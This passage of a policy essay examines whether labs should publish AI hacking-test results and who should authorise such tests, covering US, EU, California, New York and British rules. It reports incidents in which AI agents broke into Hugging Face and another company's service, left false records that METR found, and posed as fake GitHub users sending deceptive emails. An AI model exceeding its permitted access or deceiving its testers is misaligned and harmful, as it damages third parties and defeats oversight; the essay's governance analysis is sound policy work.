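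Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that their decision to publish makes no difference because a rival will soon publish the same method. They suggest that a researcher ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. If every lab published early because it expected the others to, defenders would lose whatever time the labs' restraint could have given them.

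### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every lab means well, one of them may misjudge. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take an action that affects everyone, and does so only if she believes it is good for all. When the action is in fact harmful, the member who takes it will be the one who most overestimates its value, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates it enough to act.

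If the *N* members judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts follows the formula for repeated attempts on a target, with *p* as each member's chance of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose six labs each have the same dangerous scaffold, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all six withhold it is 0.9^6, or about 53 percent, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 47 percent.

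If every lab had to agree before anyone could publish, one overcautious lab could block a harmless and useful release. The table assumes that each lab also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe release to be dangerous.

| Rule for six labs | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a safe release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab may publish | 47% | 0.0001% |
| At least four must agree | 0.13% | 1.6% |
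| All six must agree | 0.0001% | 47% |

A majority vote does well on both counts because a single mistaken lab can't decide the outcome. The figures depend on the labs making independent mistakes, but in practice they read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10 percent under every rule, and voting would achieve nothing. If 10 percent is the right error rate, the true figure for unilateral release is probably between 10 and 47 percent. That error rate may be too low for labs, since it leaves out self-interest, and a lab can gain attention and customers by publishing an impressive result. At an error rate of 20 percent, the chance that at least one of six independent labs releases the scaffold is 74 percent.

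Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence and reasoning first, though this is awkward when the evidence itself is dangerous. They could discount their own judgement, so that a lab that is alone in wanting to publish takes this as a sign that it is mistaken. Or they could defer to a vote or an institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the safety of the work. The pause held until a conference the following year produced guidelines.

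The obvious objection is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, a point that the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that some defiance corrected the balance.

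The objection holds for some kinds of disclosure but not others. An employee who reveals that a lab ignored an escape from its sandbox is in a position like Ellsberg's, and a rule that let other labs outvote her would mostly protect the labs. A lab that releases a tuned scaffold makes it available to everyone and can't take it back. The principle therefore makes sense for exploits and the most powerful methods. It makes much less sense for accidents, and it matters little for scores, because once one lab has shown that a model can take over a company network, a second such score adds little danger.

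### What secrecy hides

Scientists need the tasks and the method to check a result by repeating the work. Replication matters more than usual for hacking tests because a model may fail when testers haven't drawn out its full ability, and readers can't rule this out from a report of the failure alone.

Openness has already made some results easier to interpret. Readers can partly discount the perfect Zero Energy score because AISI disclosed its set-up error. A tester who kept the set-up secret could have omitted the error, leaving outsiders to trust a number that was partly wrong.

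A result suggesting that a model can't hack needs more checking than one showing that it can, since the lab may rely on it to release the model without special safeguards. It is also less dangerous to publish. If the model failed every task, its transcripts contain no working exploits, and the method used to test it is of little use to an attacker, at least until someone tries it on a better model. A lab that claims its model can't hack therefore has a weak excuse for withholding the evidence. When a model succeeds, the lab has more reason to withhold details, and the public can act on the warning without them.

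### The unpublished US framework

In the US, secrecy about testing frontier models has extended beyond the tests to the government's framework for them. The White House finalised this voluntary framework at the start of August 2026, under an executive order issued in June. It gives the government a 30-day preview of new models, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The tests and thresholds were classified. The framework was unclassified, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the White House would not release it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

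Critics from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that big companies had read the rules in a preview that developers of open-source models largely missed. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously, but objects that officials are choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts.

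The lawsuit has produced little so far. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but they reveal very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), a critic's account. The government then refused to produce the main documents, despite an agreement it had made with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Most of the other records are messages telling labs which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

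The case for secrecy is stronger for some parts of the scheme than for others. Keeping the test tasks secret is reasonable, since a lab could train its model on published ones. There is also some reason to hide the partners' names, because a company with early access to a powerful model is an attractive target for thieves. The government's stated reason is that the names come from confidential customer lists. The case for hiding the thresholds is less clear. A lab that knew them could aim to stay just below them, but if they are secret, outsiders can't check whether officials treat every company alike. Several labs already publish their own thresholds.

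Secrecy is hardest to defend for the rules about which developers submit a model, when they do so and who decides, because these are of little use to someone trying to break into a network. The framework may also contain sensitive technical material, but the government could remove that and publish the rest. The government says it can't separate out any part for release.

The secrecy also leaves allies unsure about their access to models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose pre-release access to American models, and the public would lose some of the most detailed independent results it now gets.

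People might accept secret tests from a body they had good reason to trust. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A tester that answers to politicians could face pressure to favour one company or punish another, and the public can't detect this if the tests, thresholds and rules are all secret.

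### Delay, redaction and vetted readers

A lab has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as waiting, removing the dangerous parts, or showing the material to selected people.

Delaying publication works best when a later event will remove most of the hazard. *CyberGym* (2025) holds back the inputs that trigger newly found flaws until there is a patch or the usual 90 days have passed, and *MobileCybench* adds its remaining flaws to the public test as their fixes come out. No patch will make an elicitation method harmless, but a lab could publish the method once open-weight models reach the score it produced, since attackers would then have that ability without it. This is better than waiting a fixed number of months, because nobody can reliably predict how long open-weight models will take to catch up. AISI cautions that its measurements of how far these models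 lag don't show whether they will match the more recent jumps at the frontier.

A delay is also useless if outsiders can easily repeat the work. While OpenAI was holding back GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to prove that point. A lab should therefore focus on delaying what is hard to reproduce, such as a scaffold that took months to build, rather than a one-line prompt.

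Redaction works well for transcripts and tasks. *ExploitBench* (2026) reproduces an open-science rule for submitted papers that would also suit labs. The rule requires researchers to list everything a reader would need to evaluate the work and to justify each item they withhold, and it encourages them to offer a partial, artificial or redacted version instead. Even when a lab withholds an item, readers can see from the list what they are missing. A redacted transcript could leave out the commands but keep the model's reasoning about whether its target was real, which is what people studying the accidents most need to see.

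Some checks require the full record, which a lab can show to vetted readers, as OpenAI did when it let METR examine the Hugging Face transcripts. But the lab chooses these readers and can restrict what they report. It can also control who repeats the experiment. *ExploitGym* ran its tests through schemes in which OpenAI and Anthropic approve people for security work, so a company could in principle turn down a critic. The arrangement would be more credible if an outside body chose the readers.

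Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak, and the calculation is the same as for the six labs. If each of 20 readers independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a file, the chance of a leak is about 18 percent. That risk would be acceptable for a redacted transcript but alarming for a collection of unpatched exploits, which only the software's makers need anyway.

### Whether the hazard is a reason not to test

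Results that a lab keeps secret are still hazardous, because someone could steal them. Bostrom calls this an "enemy hazard", and his main example is military research, where a country develops a weapon, spies obtain the plans, and the country later has to fight against it. He adds that secrets may leak faster the further ahead a country is, so a clear leader can sometimes be safer if it slows down.

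This reasoning counts against running a test only if the test would create something dangerous that the lab might fail to protect. A sealed test of a finished model creates little that is dangerous, because the model's weights already exist. The lab can also delete its exploits once the software's makers have fixed the flaws, which leaves less to steal. For most hacking tests, the information hazard is a reason to publish carefully and guard the records, not to avoid the test.

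Attack training and purpose-built scaffolds are different because the test itself creates something dangerous. Before building a scaffold it would never dare to publish, a lab should ask whether it can protect the scaffold from theft and who would benefit from the test. If the lab can publish at least the score, defenders get a warning and outsiders get something to check. If even the score must stay secret, neither group benefits directly, so the test's value to the lab's own decisions must be enough to justify the risks.

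A lab should decide what it will publish before it runs the test. It can then announce that it will release the score whatever the result, along with the number of attempts, the token limit and any errors in the set-up, and that it will withhold exploits and tuned scaffolds. Committing in advance prevents the lab from publishing only flattering results. Readers also can't infer anything from what it withholds, because it withholds the same things every time.

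## Who permits hacking tests today

In the United States, a lab seldom needs anyone else's permission to run a hacking test on its own models.

Suppose a lab wants to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, on a simulated company network that an outside firm has built. The table covers the test from proposal to release.

| Step | Who decides | Who else can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the test and switch off the safeguards | The lab | Nobody |
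| Have an outside firm build the network | The lab | The firm |
| Run the test on rented computers | The lab | The cloud provider, through its terms of service |
| Let the model attack a stranger's system | The lab | The system's owner, whose consent the law requires |
| Carry on after an alert | The lab's staff | The outside firm, if it is running the test |
| Share the model with CAISI or AISI | The lab | Nobody, and neither institute can demand it |
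| Release the model | The lab | The US government in some cases, through export controls |

The owner of a target computer has the strongest veto over a hacking test, because entering a computer without permission can be a crime. But a sealed test contains only computers that the lab or its contractors control, so this veto matters only if the test goes wrong and reaches someone else's computer.

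### Inside the lab

The labs' safety frameworks mostly govern what happens after a test. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions about safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough for release, then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors. Directors learn how capable a model is and how the company plans to restrict it, but neither framework requires them to approve a particular test, such as a week of ExploitGym with the classifiers off.

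Even more junior staff have decided whether to stop a run. In June, the OpenAI staff who traced the network scanning made that decision and let the run continue. The company's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts is an improvement, but OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it.

Managers can also pressure testers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. If that is accurate, the people best placed to refuse the tests had raised the problem but lacked the authority to act on it.

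### Contractors and government institutes

A lab's contract with an evaluation firm can specify who checks the internet connection and who may end a run. After its own incidents, Anthropic began asking outside testers to adopt rules on both. But because the lab is the customer, a firm that refuses a test may lose the work.

The same firm may also serve several labs. Irregular built the tasks in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar mistake at Meta. A misconfiguration by Irregular gave Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access it should not have had. The model found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. The distinction is fair, but it confirms that neither the labs nor their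 shared contractor had checked whether the sandbox was closed.

Government institutes also test models by agreement with the labs. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. AISI tests unreleased models from the leading labs under similar arrangements. The government asks for permission, and a lab can decline to supply a model, or a version of it without safeguards. A lab doesn't have to consult either institute before running its own tests.

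Once an institute has the model, it approves its own tests, as the labs do. Nobody outside AISI had to approve the set-up for its July tests, which gave agents a live internet connection. Nolan reports that the agents created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate real maintainers and sent deceptive emails. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

### The order of 2 June 2026

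Executive Order 14409 is the US government's main policy on testing models for hacking ability. President Trump pulled an earlier version because of concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model. The final text gives it 30 days, which A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls the most significant change.

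Section 3 of the order, which deals with frontier models, has five main elements:

1. **A classified benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with other agencies, develop a secret process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They may share the results with developers where appropriate.
2. **A designation.** The process sets a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA.
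3. **Early access.** A developer can volunteer to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The period is counted back from that limited release, which may come well before the public one.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who else gets the model early, so that those organisations can strengthen their defences.
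5. **No licensing.** Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model.

The order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing partners. It also leaves unclear whether the NSA director's "determination" refers to the threshold, to individual models, or to both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that outsiders cannot catch a mistake when one official sets the standard and applies it. The objection is reasonable even if the determination covers only one of these, because the threshold is secret and a developer may not be able to tell why its model fell above or below it.

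None of this gives anyone power over a lab's internal tests. A lab can run a hacking test without telling the government, and the government can't order it to run one or to stop. The order lets a developer ask whether a model "under development" would qualify as covered, but the developer doesn't have to ask, and by then it will probably have done much of its own testing. Designation has no stated consequence for a lab that stays out of the scheme.

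Labs may find it difficult to decline participation in practice. A&O Shearman expects participation to become nearly compulsory, because a lab that declined would risk its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. Morrison Foerster points to benefits such as influence over the choice of partners and credibility with security agencies. Both firms advise companies facing this choice, so they have some reason to stress its importance, but a lab that sells to the government would be unwise to ignore either point.

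### The August framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials met the deadline and were discussing next steps. The text is still secret, so the public knows its terms only from people who have seen it or heard about it.

According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a risk to national security, though neither phrase has a clear definition. Several agencies share the review. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. Some American developers of open-weight models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

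Nolan also reports that the government wants to review models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product, but the review comes after the most dangerous testing. Such a scheme would probably never have covered the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Under one reported term, the model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed access logs and limited access for the developer's own employees. If the term works as described, it would restrict a lab's internal use of a powerful model, which most other policies barely address. But the restriction would last at most 30 days, and it would apply to a model the lab had already tested and volunteered for review.

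Critics disagree about whether the government has taken too much power or too little. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in private. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, complains that only the companies know what is in the rulebook. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered. Both criticisms can be right, because a secret and formally voluntary scheme can put heavy pressure on a company without assuring the public that the company's tests are safe.

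### An accord, a task force and a stalled Congress

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord that does address what labs do internally. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

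If the companies follow the accord, their directors will hear more about testing than the safety frameworks required. An auditor who checked the internet connection might have caught the mistakes at Anthropic and Meta. But under the accord, auditors and directors would only review controls, and nobody would have to approve a hacking test before it starts.

It also has no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he planned to name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The text says that turning the four steps into law "over time" may make sense.

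Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, among its leaders. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, the civilian agency with the most experience of that work, has no visible role. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the task force can approve or stop a lab's tests.

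The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have a civilian body oversee frontier AI. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Fortune that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". At the end of September, Duball described Congress as deadlocked on AI legislation, which Trump opposed, and the Speaker of the House said that earlier proposals from a House task force were obsolete. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

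### Two models withdrawn under export controls

The ban on mandatory licensing applies only to powers under section 3 of the June order. That same month, the government used another law to require licences for two models.

The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that this included foreign nationals living in the US. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, though the government had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning.

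Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this kind of hacking ability "reportedly triggered" the directive, but they rely on secondary accounts, so the exact reasoning remains uncertain. The break-ins can't have been the reason, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed any before July.

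If the reports are right, Anthropic elicited an impressive ability, told the public about it, and then lost permission to sell two models abroad. A lab that expects the same treatment has a reason to test less thoroughly or to say less about the results.

Export controls can also affect who runs the tests, though that was not their stated purpose. A rule that covers every foreign person would, as worded, cover AISI and the foreign staff at an American lab. The government could therefore prevent some of the most informative outside tests while leaving the lab free to run the same tests with American employees.

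### What Europe, California and New York require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring elicitation. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce any serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who breach them.

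A voluntary code of practice explains how a developer can comply with the Act. A lab that signs it agrees to use elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of failing to draw out a model's full abilities and of the model deceiving its testers. At a minimum, the lab must draw out as much ability as the attackers relevant to a given risk could. The code's examples include scaffolds, tools, more computing power during the test, and further training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies.

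The code therefore gives a lab a legal reason to test deeply, but it doesn't require every lab to train its model for attack. The lab has to match the relevant attackers, and for a closed model these may not include anyone able to retrain it.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A lab needs good test results by the time it sells a model in Europe, but it doesn't need permission to run the tests. It is unclear how far the duty to report incidents applies to a research model the lab never intends to sell.

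California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from their own internal use of a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law sets no standard for elicitation, so a company can comply with fairly shallow tests if its framework didn't promise more thorough ones. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help a tester whose managers had ignored a warning.

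New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors originally wanted to prohibit the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but amendments made the act similar to California's law.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Match the relevant attackers | No set standard | No set standard |
| Internal use | Assess risk throughout the model's life | Cover it in the framework and send regular summaries to the state | Similar to California |
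| Time to report an incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A short reporting deadline does little if the law doesn't count the event as an incident. In California, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or injury. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in met none of these conditions.

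California has one more category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the law excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit exploits, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply to the false records METR found. But it would be hard to argue that those records made a catastrophe materially more likely. So a lab could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report, even after its model had broken into another company.

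The European code fits the case better because it counts cyberattacks involving a model as a kind of serious breach. But its five-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of its model's role. No reporting deadline would have revealed Anthropic's January incident before August, because nobody had looked.

### Why the break-ins may not be crimes

The main federal hacking law in the US is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. Authorisation comes from whoever controls the computer. A lab can therefore authorise attacks on a cyber range on its own machines, and how dangerous the model is doesn't affect whether the access is authorised. If the lab rents the machines, it also has to follow the cloud provider's terms.

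An intrusion into a stranger's system has no such permission, and a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly face charges. But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why charging OpenAI is hard. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and staff learned of the attack only afterwards. The CFAA punishes reckless damage to a computer, but only if the defendant intentionally broke into it first.

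Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident, it would read like an indictment containing the defendant's confession. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a CFAA charge under the law as it stands. He also doubts that an amendment aimed at AI would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company could say it didn't know its models might do this, and that after three or four incidents another one is "at a minimum knowing".

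Ohm's exercise shows that the agents' actions match the crime, but not whose state of mind counts. A company can be guilty because of what its employees do and intend, but a model is not an employee, and the law has no settled way to treat its reasoning as the company's intent.

Kajunju's argument fits future cases better than the first one. Even in those cases, the Justice Department's standard seems to require knowing that a model is inside a particular company's network without permission, not just that models sometimes break out. A prosecutor could try to meet that standard through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. This would require evidence that staff believed an intrusion was likely and chose not to look. A misconfigured sandbox that everyone thought was closed would not be enough, but a lab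 that kept a test running after an alert about a stranger's server would be at much greater legal risk.

The June order didn't change any of this. It directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but as A&O Shearman notes, it creates no new crime. Johnson reports that some experts would instead rely on the FTC, which could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. That approach would avoid the question of criminal intent, and the FTC's chairman now helps lead the president's task force. But Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

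### Lawsuits and good-faith research

Victims can sue under the CFAA without waiting for a prosecutor, but their claims depend on the same elements as the crimes, and the Act rules out claims for the negligent design of software. State law may give them more options. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco under California's own computer-crime statute, and that the plaintiffs reject the agents' autonomy as a defence. Another California law, in effect since January 2026, supports them by barring defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiffs still have to prove everything else, including that OpenAI had the knowledge the computer-crime statute requires.

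A victim can bring an ordinary negligence claim without proving intent, but would have to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. OpenAI's weeks of warnings would help show carelessness, though courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. The threat of such claims gives labs a reason to contain their tests, but a claim can be brought only after someone has noticed the harm and found out who caused it. The first victims Anthropic contacted had not done so.

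A lab might try to defend an accidental intrusion as security research. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy, which Bailey helped develop, telling prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, does so in a way designed to avoid harm, and uses what they learn mainly to make that kind of system safer. A researcher who probes a website for flaws and reports them fits this description.

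OpenAI's agents don't fit the description, because they entered Hugging Face to get better results on a test, and OpenAI was measuring its models' ability, not the security of Hugging Face's servers. The lab could better defend itself by saying that it never intended the access. The policy also leaves state prosecutors and private plaintiffs free to act, and the department can withdraw it.

### British law

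Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access they know is unauthorised. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so a human who knowingly did what AISI's agents tried to do in July could have committed the offence even though the attacks failed. Section 3 covers reckless damage to a computer's operation, but again only if the person knew the act was unauthorised. AISI's staff chose to connect the models to the internet, but that doesn't show they knew an agent would attack a real project.

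The Act has traditionally given security researchers no good-faith defence, and campaigners have long asked Parliament to add one. A British researcher who enters a system without permission in order to warn its owner has had to rely on prosecutors deciding that prosecution is not in the public interest.

Section 3A is more relevant to the tools a test produces. Under this section, it is an offence to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A lab can build an attack scaffold for tests on its own machines without risking this offence. If it gave the scaffold to others, it would have to consider how it believed they would use it.

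## Who should permit hacking tests

Most proposals for regulating frontier AI concern the release of a model, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, several of them on models that customers could not yet use. In October, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that safeguards must also address "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" (*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, 2026). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) had called the use of models inside the companies that build them a key source of both benefits and risks.

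A country could assign the power to permit a hacking test in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | Who applies | What they must show | Who can refuse or stop the test | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab decides alone | The test team, to its managers | Whatever the lab's own rules require | The lab | The lab, if a victim finds out and sues |
| The lab decides, but an outside reviewer can object | The lab, which sends the reviewer its plan | That the test is contained and someone is watching it | The lab, after hearing any objection | The lab, with an ignored objection as evidence against it |
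| A standing committee with outside members approves | The test team, to the committee | That the result matters and no safer test would do | The committee | The lab |
| The government licenses the test | The lab, to an agency | That it meets legal standards | The agency, subject to the courts | The lab, while the agency answers to the legislature |
| Only government or cleared facilities run it | The lab or facility, to the government | That the test is needed and the premises are secure | The government | Whoever runs the facility |

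### Leaving the decision to the lab

A lab's staff know the model and the test software better than anyone else, and they can stop a run within minutes. But their employer gains from finishing tests quickly, while people outside the lab bear much of the damage if a model escapes. Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that somebody has to make sure the labs' decisions serve the public interest.

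Liability could push labs in that direction without requiring anyone to approve tests. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Senator Josh Hawley summed up the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it". The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, has drafted a state law that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute mainly objects that labs use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that build on their models. The draft may therefore help those businesses more than it helps victims of tests such as Hugging Face, which was not in their position when OpenAI's agents broke in.

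Damages also deter a lab only if victims discover who harmed them. Suppose a break-in costs its victim $1 million, and victims trace one break-in in four. The lab expects to pay an average of $250,000 per break-in, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent one, unless courts award four times the loss. Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September for an injunction against entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI says the suit is without merit. If the court granted the injunction, a second break-in could put the company in contempt of court even if the victim lost very little.

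### An outside reviewer who can object

Two draft bills would give outsiders a formal role in checking labs. One is a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who sponsor the FRONTIER Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers would have to report accidents to CAISI and submit to audits by CAISI-licensed organisations.

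The other draft came from Anthropic, which pitched it privately to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a lab and its models. The lab could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

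Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak of the draft bill put Anthropic on the defensive. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

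Both drafts are poorly suited to hacking tests because periodic audits would seldom catch a badly contained test before it starts. OpenAI's agents spent only three days attacking Hugging Face's systems, so an evaluator could meet Anthropic's 72-hour deadline and still report too late to help. The damage was also far below the draft's threshold for government action.

The rule on payment is too weak as well. An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result still wants the next contract. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns that relying on customers for income could lead evaluators to favour them. It suggests that a public body negotiate access to the models on the evaluators' behalf. If that body also chose the evaluator and collected the fee from the lab, an evaluator could object without risking its income.

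An outside reviewer with the right to object would have been useful on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after an alert. The staff would have had to explain their reasons to the reviewer. If the reviewer had objected and OpenAI had overruled them, Hugging Face could later have used the objection as evidence of carelessness.

### A standing committee

A committee could refuse a test outright. Universities have long used such committees for research, and the 2026 pathogen policy relies on them for its first review. The AI companies' September accord provides for a committee of independent directors, but it only receives reports.

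A committee could include the kinds of people a test might harm, such as an open-source software maintainer or a hospital security chief. They would probably ask questions that a test team on a deadline might skip, such as whether the test needs an internet connection. The committee would also need enough security engineers to judge the answers.

A committee shared by several labs would be better than a separate one at each. Irregular's misconfigured tests affected both Anthropic and Meta, and a shared committee that heard about one mistake could have asked the other lab to check. It would also depend less on any single company. But it would see competitors' unreleased work, so its members could not work for any of the labs, which would exclude many of the best-qualified people.

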